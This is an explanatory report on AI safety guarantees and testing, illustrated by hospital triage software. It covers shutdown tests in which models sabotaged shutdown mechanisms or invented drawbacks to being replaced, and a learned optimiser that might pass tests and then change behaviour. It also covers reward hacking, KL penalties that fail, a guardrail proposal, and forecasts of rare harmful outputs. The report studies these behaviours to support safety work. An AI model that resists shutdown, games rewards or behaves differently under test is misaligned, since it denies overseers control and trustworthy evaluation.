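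Another model then held conversations of up to eight turns with the trained models in 36 scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar events, and a judge rated self-preservation from 1 to 10. The behaviour carried over to these longer conversations. A conversation that scored 8 contained clear arguments against shutdown but no refusal or deception. The experiment shows what training on examples can add to a model, but not what prediction produces on its own.

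Much stronger behaviour has appeared in tests of models that have usually also been trained with reinforcement learning. *Existential Indifference* (2026) describes experiments by the research group Palisade in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to complete a task up to 97% of the time, despite explicit instructions not to interfere. It also describes a test in which a model decides whether to approve a software upgrade, sometimes as the system already in use and sometimes as its proposed replacement. Some models invented drawbacks to switching when they were facing replacement, and dismissed equivalent drawbacks when they were the proposed replacement.

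Results from shutdown tests on models rewarded for finishing tasks should not count as evidence about pure imitators, because such models may resist shutdown just to finish a task. Running the same tests on copies of one model saved after each training stage would help show where the behaviour comes from.

A hospital has little reason to expect software trained on nurses' records to seek power, but software that predicts nurses well may reproduce what they do for ordinary aims, such as avoiding blame. The hospital could test this by giving the software a case in which its earlier advice was wrong and the patient has come back worse, then checking whether it reports the mistake. A second test could present the same case with a notice that the supplier will replace any version found to have made such errors. Whatever the results, the surrounding program should prevent the software from editing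 the record of its own advice.

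## What has been proved safe, and under which assumptions

Unlike a test of the software on a case that went wrong, a proof can cover cases that nobody has tried, provided they meet its assumptions. The proofs closest to what the hospital wants concern an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, and a predictor that estimates what is true instead of copying what people write. Researchers have also proved that a popular safeguard, keeping an agent close to an imitator, can fail.

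### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents an imitator designed for situations that never restart. In DAgger and similar methods, an imitator can attempt a task many times from the beginning, but nobody can restart a conversation with a patient who has already followed bad advice.

The imitator holds a list of models of the demonstrator, each with a starting weight. Whenever it sees the demonstrator act, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It chooses each action as follows:

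1. It keeps every model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all the models ranked above it. The designers choose α, and a smaller value keeps more models.
2. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of these models gives.
3. It acts with those probabilities. If the models disagree, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it lets the demonstrator choose.

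Suppose the list has two models of how a nurse answers a message about chest pain. They start with equal weights, and model A is correct.

| Action | Model A | Model B | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call a doctor | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Ask a question | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Tell the patient to rest | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Let the nurse choose | – | – | 0.3 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the two models and at first tell the patient to rest 15% of the time, but this imitator never does, because model A gives that advice zero probability.

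Each time the nurse chooses to call a doctor, the odds on model A rise by a factor of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. With α = 0.001, model B drops out after 18 such answers, which takes about 67 messages on average. The imitator then copies model A and stops asking about chest pain.

### What the theorems guarantee

Let w be the starting weight of the correct model. Cohen and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − α/w, this model always remains among those the imitator keeps. In the example, this bound is 99.8%.

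They also limited how often the imitator asks. If θₜ is its chance of asking at step t and N is the number of possible actions, then over all time

expected Σ θₜ³ ≤ N · (24/w + 12) / α³

The proof relies on wrong models losing weight when they predict the demonstrator badly. When the models disagree, the learner asks questions, and the answers reduce the weight of the models that were wrong. Questions become rarer because the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is finite, but they may never stop. For instance, if the chance of asking at step t is 1/√t, the sum of cubes is finite, yet the learner asks about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and continues to ask more.

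The third guarantee concerns rare events. While the correct model is among those kept, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. The demonstrator chooses only when the imitator asks, which happens with probability θ, so the total chance of any action is at most (1 + θ) times its chance with the demonstrator in charge. If the chance of asking averaged no more than 1% in every possible 50-step case, no outcome could be more than 1.01⁵⁰, or 1.64, times as likely as with a nurse in charge, and any outcome that a nurse would never cause would remain impossible.

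Nobody knows in advance how often the imitator will ask, so the general theorem uses the limit on questions instead. Let p be the probability that the demonstrator would cause some bad event within t steps, and S the right-hand side of the formula above. For very small p, the probability that the imitator causes the event while the correct model is still among those kept is at most about

t² · S / (log 1/p)³

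This bound tends to zero as p does, so events that are unlikely enough under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator. But the bound is far too loose to be useful. In the two-model example, S is 180 billion, whereas the true sum of cubes is about 1.8. Over 50 steps, the bound falls below 1 only if p is smaller than about 1 in 10^33,000.

In simulation, the method did much better than its bound. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who picks restaurants for three clients, each of whom leaves if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator had about half a million models to choose from. Each run had 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which involved a client's request. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client ever left.

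### Why nobody can run it on a real task

The guarantees require the list to contain an exactly correct model of the demonstrator. They also require α to be well below w. The designers do not know w, and Cohen and colleagues offer no general way to estimate it. The theorem on rare events also assumes that the world responds the same way to an action whoever chose it, so it would not apply if patients wrote differently to software than to a nurse.

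One way to make the list long enough is to include every computer program and give shorter programs more weight. Those weights can't be computed exactly, because there is no general way to tell which programs will ever finish. Restricting the list to programs that run quickly makes the method computable in principle, but not in practice, since there are about 10³⁰¹ programs of 1,000 bits. A longer list also gives the correct model a smaller weight, and because α has to be smaller than that weight, the limit on questions grows with the fourth power of 1/w. Watching the demonstrator for a while before starting would usually help by raising the correct model's weight.

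Developers can approximate the method by training several imitators and requesting help when their outputs differ. Cohen and colleagues cite an experiment in which this made an imitator more robust. The hospital's supplier could train five copies of its software with different random seeds and pass a message to a nurse whenever the copies gave different answers. But if all five had learned to call a doctor only when the red flag was present, none would call a doctor after the flags were gone, and no nurse would see the message because their answers would match. The theorem rules this out only under the assumption that the correct model is on the list.

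### Staying close to an imitator

When developers train an imitator further with reinforcement learning, they usually add a KL penalty to stop the agent from doing anything that the people it copied would not do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, by Cohen and colleagues, explains why this can fail even with an ideal Bayesian imitator.

The penalty measures divergence from the imitator, which only approximates the people it imitates. Suppose nurses never send an empty reply, but the imitator gives one a probability of 1%. An agent that always sends an empty reply has a divergence from the imitator of log 100, or about 4.6, per reply, but its divergence from the nurses is infinite.

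The gap is widest in new situations. Suppose the hospital is about to open a new clinic, and compare two explanations of the nurses' records:

- Nurses will go on behaving as they have done.
- Nurses will go on behaving as they have done until the new clinic opens, and will then answer every message with "Thank you".

Both fit the records equally well, but the second takes longer to describe, say by 30 bits, so an imitator acting alone would almost never follow it. A reinforcement learner can follow it with a total divergence from the imitator of about 30 bits. After a few such replies, the imitator starts to predict more of them, so continuing adds almost no divergence. Over 10,000 replies, the average divergence is 0.003 bits per reply.

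The theorem makes this general. Let K(·) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, U the reward that the agent is trying to maximise and E an event that has never happened before. Once E happens, for any score v below the best achievable, some policy scores above v with a divergence from the imitator of at most

K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ) + d bits

Here ξ is the probability that the imitator assigned to everything that has happened so far, and d is a small constant. Scores are expected values under the imitator's model of the world.

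The proof takes any program that predicts the demonstrator and adds an instruction to search for a high-scoring plan once E has happened. This lengthens the program by no more than the number of bits above, and no existing data count against the modified program because E is new. The imitator must therefore give these modified programs some weight, which limits how far a policy that follows the plan can diverge from the imitator.

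The bound has no term for the amount of training data or for the demonstrators' good behaviour. More data still raise K(E), because they use up the simplest new events, but Cohen and colleagues proved that K(E) rises more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit.

The theorem does not by itself predict disaster. Its result is dangerous only if near-maximal reward involves something harmful, such as taking control of the reward itself. The theorem also assumes an ideal imitator, which is impossible to build. And it shows that the penalty allows a bad policy, not that training would find one.

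### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B, before any fine-tuning. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. The agent's reward was how positive the student's replies were, as scored from 0 to 1 by another model. The agent also started from Mixtral, and the researchers built it so that its total divergence from Mixtral over a conversation could not exceed 10 nats in some runs or 20 in others. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.)

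With 20 nats of divergence, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral and scored 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, and staying silent after that added little. With 10 nats, the agent also tended towards silence but could not maintain it as reliably. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's conversations to be better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7%.

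A budget of 10 nats can make an event with a 1 in 22,000 chance certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, so the agent had probably moved further from real teachers than from the model. The silence was no less frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget, and it was more frequent with a budget of 20 nats. Developers who look only at the average divergence per token would miss this.

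The experiment supports the claim that a reinforcement learner can exploit simple behaviour that an imitator has not ruled out. It did not test whether behaviour tends to be simple because it comes close to the maximum reward. The outcome was bad but not catastrophic, and the model is old.

Cohen and colleagues propose measuring divergence from the cautious imitator described above instead. As long as the correct model is among those it keeps, that imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does, so any agent within a given divergence of the imitator is at least as close to the demonstrator. In the chest-pain example, an agent that always told patients to rest would diverge by 1.9 nats from the averaging imitator on the first message, but infinitely from the cautious one.

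The agent would sometimes have to stop and ask for help, because there might be no complete set of actions that is close enough. The restriction could also prevent it from finding useful strategies that people would never have tried. Nobody knows how to approximate the cautious imitator efficiently. Where a catastrophe is possible, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse using several trained models unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every relevant explanation.

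### Scientist AI: separating what people say from what is true

The central part of the Scientist AI proposal is a predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. The proposal does not involve copying a demonstrator. Bengio and colleagues argue that such a predictor can describe agents and their plans without having plans of its own.

A contextualised dataset labels each record as either a factual observation or a communication act. Factual observations are direct measurements, outputs of computer programs and proven results. Nearly everything else is a communication act, which records that a named source said something at a certain time. For example, the flat-Earth society's website enters the data as evidence of what the society claims, not as a fact about the shape of the Earth.

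Training also has to address that separate question. Whenever a record contains a claim, the system must treat its truth as one possible explanation for why somebody made it. In the earlier example, an imitator learned to recommend bed rest for back pain because 70% of nurses did. A Scientist AI could give a 70% probability to "a nurse will recommend bed rest" and a much lower one to "bed rest speeds recovery", if other evidence counted against the second claim.

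The target of training is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a prior and the fixed dataset. Bengio and colleagues call this target honest because it does not depend on the effects an answer would have. The posterior can still be wrong if the data are poor.

Bengio and colleagues specify what the labelling step must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it. This is a serious gap because the distinction between claims and facts depends on this step. If a labelling program processed a trillion statements and wrongly marked one in a million as fact, the dataset would contain a million false facts. Treating doubtful records as communication acts should reduce such errors. The argument also assumes that the predictor will understand factual questions in fields where it has seen almost only people's claims, and Bengio and colleagues say this needs testing.

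### Training that ignores consequences

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a Brazilian footballer forecasting a World Cup match, who can make a forecast of defeat come true by playing badly. Consequence-invariant training is meant to ensure that a predictor gains nothing by influencing events in this way.

The condition applies to the training objective, the parameter updates and the choice of which version to keep. None of these may use the effects of the predictor's answers, whether expected or observed. The predictor can still learn to forecast those effects. Developers may add observed effects to the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary records.

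Bengio and colleagues also give a formal version based on symmetry. Suppose a marker starts at 0 and moves one step left or right at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast, as long as that forecast is between 25% and 75%. Any forecast in that range is correct, so accuracy alone would not stop a predictor from steering the marker to position 5. The predictor could do this by forecasting 75% whenever the marker was left of 5 and 25% whenever it was right of 5.

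The prior is symmetric between left and right, so a consequence-invariant predictor must give mirror-image answers. If it forecasts 75% at position 3, it must forecast 25% at position −3. Steering to 5 would require 75% at both positions, so consequence invariance rules it out. The condition still allows steering to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

Bengio and colleagues proved that the posterior meets this condition. A partly trained predictor may not, because its errors can be lopsided, so they require only that training treat mirror-image predictors alike. They acknowledge that this is hard to verify from a system's behaviour.

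### The guardrail

Before releasing an answer, the system uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if it releases the answer and if it withholds it. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm, log(p/(1 − p)), by a set amount or more, the system withholds it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) developed earlier theory for such guardrails in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* and ended with open problems in making them practical.

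In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. If the chance of harm were 1% without the release, releasing the figure would raise the log-odds of harm by 3.7, and the system would refuse to answer.

If each of 50 answers raised the log-odds of harm by 0.1 and the effects accumulated, the odds would rise about 148-fold, enough to raise a risk of one in 10,000 to 1.5%. Bengio and colleagues therefore separately assume that the guardrail would keep total risk acceptable if the predictor matched the posterior exactly. Developers would have to check this assumption for each use.

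The guardrail also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice. A patient with chest pain who gets no reply may come to harm, so the hospital would have to pass withheld messages to a nurse.

### The theorem on dangerous predictors

Chance partly determines which predictor training produces, and Bengio and colleagues want to limit the probability that this predictor is dangerous. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. They take the probabilities for this comparison from the posterior.

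They sort all possible predictors into bands with similar losses. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the parameters are random. C is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. At every stage of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C · R

The probability of a dangerous predictor is the sum, over all bands, of the chance that training is in that band times the share of dangerous predictors there. Each share is at most C · R and the chances add up to 1, so the probability is at most C · R.

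If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. If C were a billion, the upper bound would be 1, which is true of any probability. Nobody can calculate either number directly for a real system, so the safety case depends on arguments that both are small.

Bengio and colleagues also offer a simpler result that does not depend on the argument about C. If the predictor converges to the posterior and the guardrail is adequate for the posterior, the system becomes safe in the limit. This result does not guarantee safety after any finite amount of training.

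### Are dangerous predictors rare?

Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that predictors with agency make up an exponentially small part of the space of all predictors. The formal paper illustrates this with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The guardrail would have to make 10,000 errors, all in the harmful direction, to let the chatbot seriously harm 100 users over 100 critical turns each. If each error had an independent 1% chance of occurring, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

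The weak point is the independence of errors, which Bengio and colleagues say the theorem does not assume. A neural network uses the same parameters for all its answers, so its errors can share a cause. If one predictor in 100 had learned that gradual pressure on a user is harmless, that one mistake could cause all 10,000 errors, and the probability of making them all would be 1%. The errors of the hospital classifiers that relied on markers instead of lungs also had a shared cause. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be much more common if harmful errors happen to lie in directions that barely affect the loss.

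A commenter raised a similar objection in an online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the 2025 paper that proposed Scientist AI. The commenter argued that even without a hidden goal, the equivalent of persistent goals could arise wherever the system's model of the world fails to match reality. Learned optimisers also raise this worry. Bengio and colleagues answer that, whatever their cause, the errors would have to fit together across many questions to do serious harm, and that training does not reward that pattern.

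The reply is reasonable for C, since a search with no signal pointing towards harm should not often find it. It supports the claim about R less. Researchers could test both claims by looking for dangerous predictors among those with similar losses, or by checking whether any information available to the training algorithm predicts which ones are dangerous. Finding many dangerous predictors would refute the argument, but a failure to find any would not prove it.

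The predictor's answers might also omit information it has learned. Bengio and colleagues require it to explain its answers through statements whose probabilities it must also estimate, which makes a false explanation harder to sustain. They accept that this only partly solves the problem, because some of what the predictor has learned may not be expressible in words.

### What the guarantee leaves out

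The theorem covers one predictor that might be misaligned, and Bengio and colleagues exclude several other sources of harm:

- honest, uncoordinated mistakes that come from too little data or computation;
- people who deliberately misuse accurate answers;
- hazards that the data do not reveal;
- priors or datasets that somebody has designed to produce harmful answers;
- several predictors interacting.

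The theorem excludes hidden hazards because it uses the posterior to measure danger. Suppose two medicines are dangerous together, but nothing in the data suggests it. The posterior probability of harm is then low, so the guardrail allows advice to take both, and the predictor still counts as safe under the theorem.

Designers must also define the harm the guardrail should prevent, which is a smaller version of the specification problem. Bengio and colleagues call this very difficult and do not attempt it. They say that a definition able to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the whole alignment problem. In their design, the definition affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis, and training does not push the predictor to find loopholes in it. The guardrail would still let through any harm the definition omitted.

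### Selection on accuracy, and putting agency back

Bengio and colleagues require developers to compare versions of a predictor only on fixed data, because keeping the version whose forecasts were most accurate in use would select on the forecasts' consequences. If developers follow this rule, it prevents such selection within one training run, but it is harder to see how it could bind customers. If hospitals could choose among several suppliers and renewed contracts with those whose predictors were most accurate, they would be selecting on consequences even if every supplier trained correctly.

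A more immediate objection is that a predictor can be turned into an agent. Someone could list possible actions, use the predictor to estimate how likely each is to achieve a goal, and carry out the one most likely to succeed. 80,000 Hours raised this with Bengio in a 2026 interview, and he agreed. He intends to build such agents, also using the predictor to assess whether each action is safe.

The more plans an agent tries in its search for the best action, the more likely it is to find a harmful one that the predictor wrongly approves. If the predictor wrongly approved one harmful plan in 10,000, an agent that tried 10,000 different harmful plans would have a 63% chance of finding one that it approved. Bengio compares this danger to jailbreaking, where users search for prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Part of his response is to have the predictor estimate how reliable each of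 its answers is, and to reject any plan for which the estimate is too uncertain. That would help only if the estimates remained sound for the unusual plans that a search turns up.

The formal paper's theorem covers a predictor that answers questions or declines to answer them, but the hospital wants software that gives advice and books appointments. The paper puts any agency in separate code that people can inspect, and leaves the safety of the resulting agent for future work.

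## What testing can bound, and what it cannot

The hospital has no proof that covers its software, so it will have to rely mostly on tests. Tests can put an upper limit on a failure rate, while the minimum error rates derived earlier give a lower limit. The calculation is the same whether or not training used a reward.

### The rule of three

Suppose the software harms a patient in a share p of cases, independently from one case to the next. The chance that n test cases all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large enough to make this chance less than 5%, testers who see n clean cases can reject that value of p. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies

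(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · log(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, log(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95% confidence means that if the true failure rate were above 3/n, fewer than 5% of such tests would show no failures.

If the hospital will accept at most one harmful case in 10,000, it needs 30,000 clean cases. At ten minutes of a nurse's time per case, checking them would take 5,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. Good software can also fail this test by bad luck. Software that harms one patient in 100,000, ten times better than the limit, would still have at least one failure in about a quarter of such tests. The hospital can allow for this by testing more cases and accepting a failure or two:

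| Failures allowed | Cases needed | Chance that the better software passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 47,500 | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 97% |

These figures assume the nurses recognise every harmful case. If they miss a fifth, the first row needs 37,500 cases instead of 30,000.

### When a clean test misleads

The limit applies only to the mix of cases in the test. Suppose the software mishandles one message in 500 about chest pain and makes no other harmful mistakes. If 1% of test messages mention chest pain, the failure rate is one in 50,000, and the software has a 55% chance of handling 30,000 cases without a harmful mistake. In a heart clinic where 20% of messages mention chest pain, it would fail in one case in 2,500, four times the hospital's limit.

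If no kind of case is more than k times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate can be at most k times higher, and the limit becomes 3k/n. For the heart clinic k is 20, so testers would need 600,000 cases without a failure to bound the rate at 1 in 10,000. The test sets no limit on the failure rate for kinds of case that could never have appeared in it. The software's replies also change which situations arise, so it has to conduct the test conversations itself.

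Related cases cause a different problem. Suppose testers write 300 patient stories and have actors play each one 100 times. This gives 30,000 conversations, but if the story alone determines whether the software fails, there are only 300 independent trials and the limit is 1%.

Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence. If a supplier tests 20 versions that are all exactly at the limit, using fresh cases for each, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. A buyer who sees only a passing test will be too confident in that version.

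Finally, the software may behave differently in testing than in use. A learned optimiser that planned to change its behaviour once testing ended could pass any number of tests. Software with no such plan can also pass if its fault depends on something the tests leave out, such as one clinic's name.

Testing on real patients reduces these differences. The hospital could start with a few live cases, review every one and expand only while it finds no failures. After 300 cases without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 1%, and after 3,000 it would be 0.1%. But any failures would harm patients. If the true rate were one in 1,000 and nobody stopped the trial, 30,000 live cases would harm about 30 people.

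### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

A test of 1,000 cases with no failures supports an upper limit of only 0.3% on the failure rate. It also counts every safe reply the same, even though one may have had a one in ten chance of being harmful and another a one in a million chance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to forecast failures that have not yet happened.

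They first measure each test query's probability of producing the bad behaviour, either from the model's own word probabilities or by sampling many replies. They then take the ten highest probabilities and fit a curve to them. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n exceeds. The curve is

−log Q(n) = C · n^(−k)

where C and k are fitted constants. Statistical theory gives some reason to expect this shape at the extreme end of many distributions, though not all.

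Suppose the hospital's supplier measures 1,000 messages. One in 100 has at least a one in a million chance of getting a dangerous reply, and the worst has a one in 10,000 chance. The logarithm has shrunk by a third for a tenfold increase in n, so the forecast shrinks it by another third for each further factor of ten:

| One message in | Chance of a dangerous reply | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
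| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

An ordinary test of these 1,000 messages would almost certainly have been clean.

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a language model write requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured the probability that each of four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would give a particular harmful answer. They then used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000.

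The forecasts' average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the scores. Underestimates matter more here than overestimates because they make a system look safer than it is.

Jones and colleagues also tried a more realistic measure on Claude 3.5 Haiku, counting how often sampled replies contained a key ingredient. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether at least one request would succeed more than half the time.

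The method assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same source, and that the worst cases are extreme versions of milder ones in the test. It would probably miss the habit tied to one clinic's name, because messages without the name may not raise the probability of closing a case early even slightly. The hospital could use such a forecast to decide where to test further, but not as a substitute for the 95% limit.

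### Why no finite audit is complete

Some researchers argue that testing cannot establish safety at all. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) proves that for any finite set of tests there is a policy (a rule for choosing outputs) that passes them all and fails catastrophically on some other input. The proof chooses an input outside the test set and defines a policy that fails there and is safe everywhere else. The proof is correct, and it applies equally to systems trained with or without a reward and to people, such as nurses.

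It does not conflict with the rule of three. If the bad policy fails on one of a billion equally likely messages, its failure rate is far below the hospital's limit. Random testing cannot rule out that policy, but it can put an upper bound on how often patients will run into such flaws.

The existence of a bad policy also does not show that training will produce it. Suppose a system must answer 30 yes-or-no questions, and its training data give the answers to 20 of them. There are 1,024 ways to answer the other ten, and only one is entirely right. If training chose among them at random, no system would do better than chance on questions outside its training data. Many systems do, so training strongly favours some policies over others. The snow and hospital shortcuts show that it sometimes favours a wrong one, and it takes an experiment to discover when it does.

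Yao tries to close this gap by arguing that safe policies occupy zero volume among a network's possible parameter settings, so training would almost never reach one. The proof contains a mistake. It uses a safety margin that varies continuously with the parameters, then claims that an arbitrarily small change can push any safe network below the required margin. If a network had some margin to spare, all networks with close enough parameters would also be safe. In Yao's own simulation, 186 of 50,000 random linear policies (0.372%) kept the probability of a hazard below 1%.

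### Checking the code instead of sampling

The hospital cannot count on replacing sampling with a program that examines the software and proves it never fails. Yao shows that, under a standard assumption, no efficient program can do this for every possible policy. Given a logical formula with m yes-or-no variables, one can build a policy that acts safely when the formula is true and unsafely when it is false. This policy is always safe only if the formula is true for all 2ᵐ combinations of values. A fast, general safety checker could therefore quickly recognise such formulas, and most computer scientists doubt that any fast method for doing so exists.

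The result concerns perfect or nearly perfect safety, because the proof covers only tolerated failure rates below 2^(−m), where m is the number of variables. This threshold falls as variables are added. With 30 variables it is slightly below one in a billion, so the proof does not cover a tolerance of one in a billion for systems with 30 or more variables. Yao mistakenly claims that this tolerance falls in the hard region for any sufficiently complex system. Three billion random cases without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion, however many variables there were.

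Yao also argues that the work needed for checking can grow exponentially. The argument uses a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. The example policy misbehaves whenever the first bit of the function's output is 1. But that happens for about half of all inputs, so ten random tests would miss it only about once in 1,000 attempts. Defeating random testing would require a much rarer trigger.

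Neither argument uses the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that solving a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. OpenAI refuted ETH in October 2026, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation. Any argument that relied on ETH to show that checking safety takes exponential time now needs other support, though its conclusion may still be true.

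Yao's first result assumes only that P and NP differ, roughly that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but that no fast method can find. Whether P and NP differ was still an open question in November 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). The earlier result on efficient learning with misspecified models makes a similar assumption about NP, so it does not depend on ETH either.

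The refutation will not make safety checks faster in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the version of OpenAI's algorithm with the best proven speed tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

### Can anyone specify harm completely?

A test also needs a definition of failure. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no specification can capture harm completely. Let H(O) be the uncertainty about which situations are truly harmful, and I(O;I) the information that the specification provides about them. Young claims that

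I(O;I) < H(O)

whenever harm is defined outside the system. The proof sketch starts from the premise that an external standard must contain information the specification lacks, which nearly assumes the conclusion. Suppose a regulator defines a harmful dose as anything above 4 grams. That definition is outside the software, but the software can contain exactly the same rule.

Young's argument is stronger where people disagree about what counts as harm. If a hospital can treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries, "minimise harm" does not settle the choice. The same problem arises whether designers write a reward, collect demonstrations or write test instructions. Hospital staff can still agree on a narrower list of harms, such as missed heart attacks and dangerous doses, and limit how often those occur.

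Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that a fixed specification of values cannot remain adequate as systems become more capable and autonomous. The argument combines three claims:

- Records of what people choose do not establish what they ought to choose.
- Some human values conflict, and no common scale can rank them.
- A system's own operation changes the world, so the concepts in its specification may stop fitting.

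Each problem has a partial remedy, but Spizzirri argues that the remedies undermine one another. For instance, designers could keep conflicting values separate instead of combining them into one score, but the system must still choose one action, and records of past choices cannot establish which value should take priority. Spizzirri does not claim to have proved that no fixed specification could work.

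The third claim is the most useful to the hospital. If patients learn that writing "chest pain" gets them a doctor sooner, some will write it for other complaints, and the phrase will no longer mean what it did in the nurses' records. This could happen with a reward, written principles or a frozen imitator. Spizzirri says the trap begins when people stop revising a specification, but accepts that fixed ones are often adequate for limited tools that people monitor.

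The rule of three applies only to the version the hospital tested. A retrained version may have different flaws, so the earlier 30,000 clean cases do not establish a limit on its failure rate unless the hospital can show that the relevant behaviour has not changed.

### When training searches for the flaw

The arguments so far apply with or without a reward. Other results concern only systems that optimise one.

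Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy reward is safe to optimise. They call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward. If all stochastic policies are available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards has the same average for every policy.

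The average true reward and the average proxy reward are both linear in how often the agent takes each action in each situation. Suppose the true reward counts closed cases plus correct answers, while the proxy counts only closed cases. A change that closes one more case but loses two correct answers raises the proxy by 1 and lowers the true reward by 1. If only a few policies are possible, that change may be unavailable, so an imperfect proxy can be unhackable.

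Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, estimate how much information a safe proxy needs. They study objectives that score outcomes, and an agent that knows its environment and maximises the proxy. Let V be the lowest acceptable value, and v a slightly raised estimate of the value from maximising an arbitrary reward. Let a be the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments and taken for the most attainable outcome. Then a safe proxy must contain at least

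D(V ‖ v) / a bits

of information about the true reward, where D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V and v. If V is 0.5 and v is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If a is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. A judge's choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so the designers would need at least 4 million comparisons. The number is so large because most outcomes are unattainable in any particular environment, so the proxy has to identify many safe alternatives.

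The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns it is bad to flood one town learns nothing about flooding another. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes that share a value, but the agent still cannot generalise from one group to another. People's preferences have much more structure than this, so the calculation is more useful for explaining the danger than for estimating how many comparisons a real system needs.

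In the setting Marklund and colleagues study, random or simple behaviour is safe because causing a catastrophe takes skill. An untrained robot falls over, whereas a very capable robot maximising an arbitrary reward might rearrange the world. In a hospital, however, even a random reply to someone with chest pain could be fatal. Marklund and colleagues class imitation separately because it scores actions directly, so their theorem does not apply to it, but that does not prove that imitation is safe.

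They also show that limiting an agent's optimisation can make some imperfect proxies useful. Their proof uses a penalty on distance from policies chosen without knowledge of the particular environment. The earlier result on staying close to an imitator shows why developers cannot assume every such penalty will prevent harm.

Training on a reward makes a harmful behaviour more likely if that behaviour raises the score. Pure imitation on fixed data can also produce the behaviour, through a copied mistake, a shortcut or chance, but the payoff from exploiting a flaw does not make that behaviour more likely. The imitator's errors can still be common and share a cause.

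A test result can become outdated when the software changes. Suppose 30,000 clean replies put an upper bound of one in 10,000 on the software's rate of harmful replies. The supplier then has it draft 100 replies to each message and send the one that scores highest for patient satisfaction. Choosing the best of 100 can make a harmful reply up to 100 times as likely, so the bound rises to one in 100. Reinforcement learning on the same score could raise the rate further, and there is no fixed factor by which to adjust the bound, so the hospital would have to test the changed system again.

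Users can also search for inputs that produce the output they want. A patient who wants antibiotics might keep rewording a request until the software agrees, learning from each refusal. The hospital should therefore ask some testers to try to make the software fail. They may find flaws that ordinary cases miss. If they find none, the rule of three still cannot bound the failure rate for determined users, because the testers' attempts are not a random sample of what those users will try.
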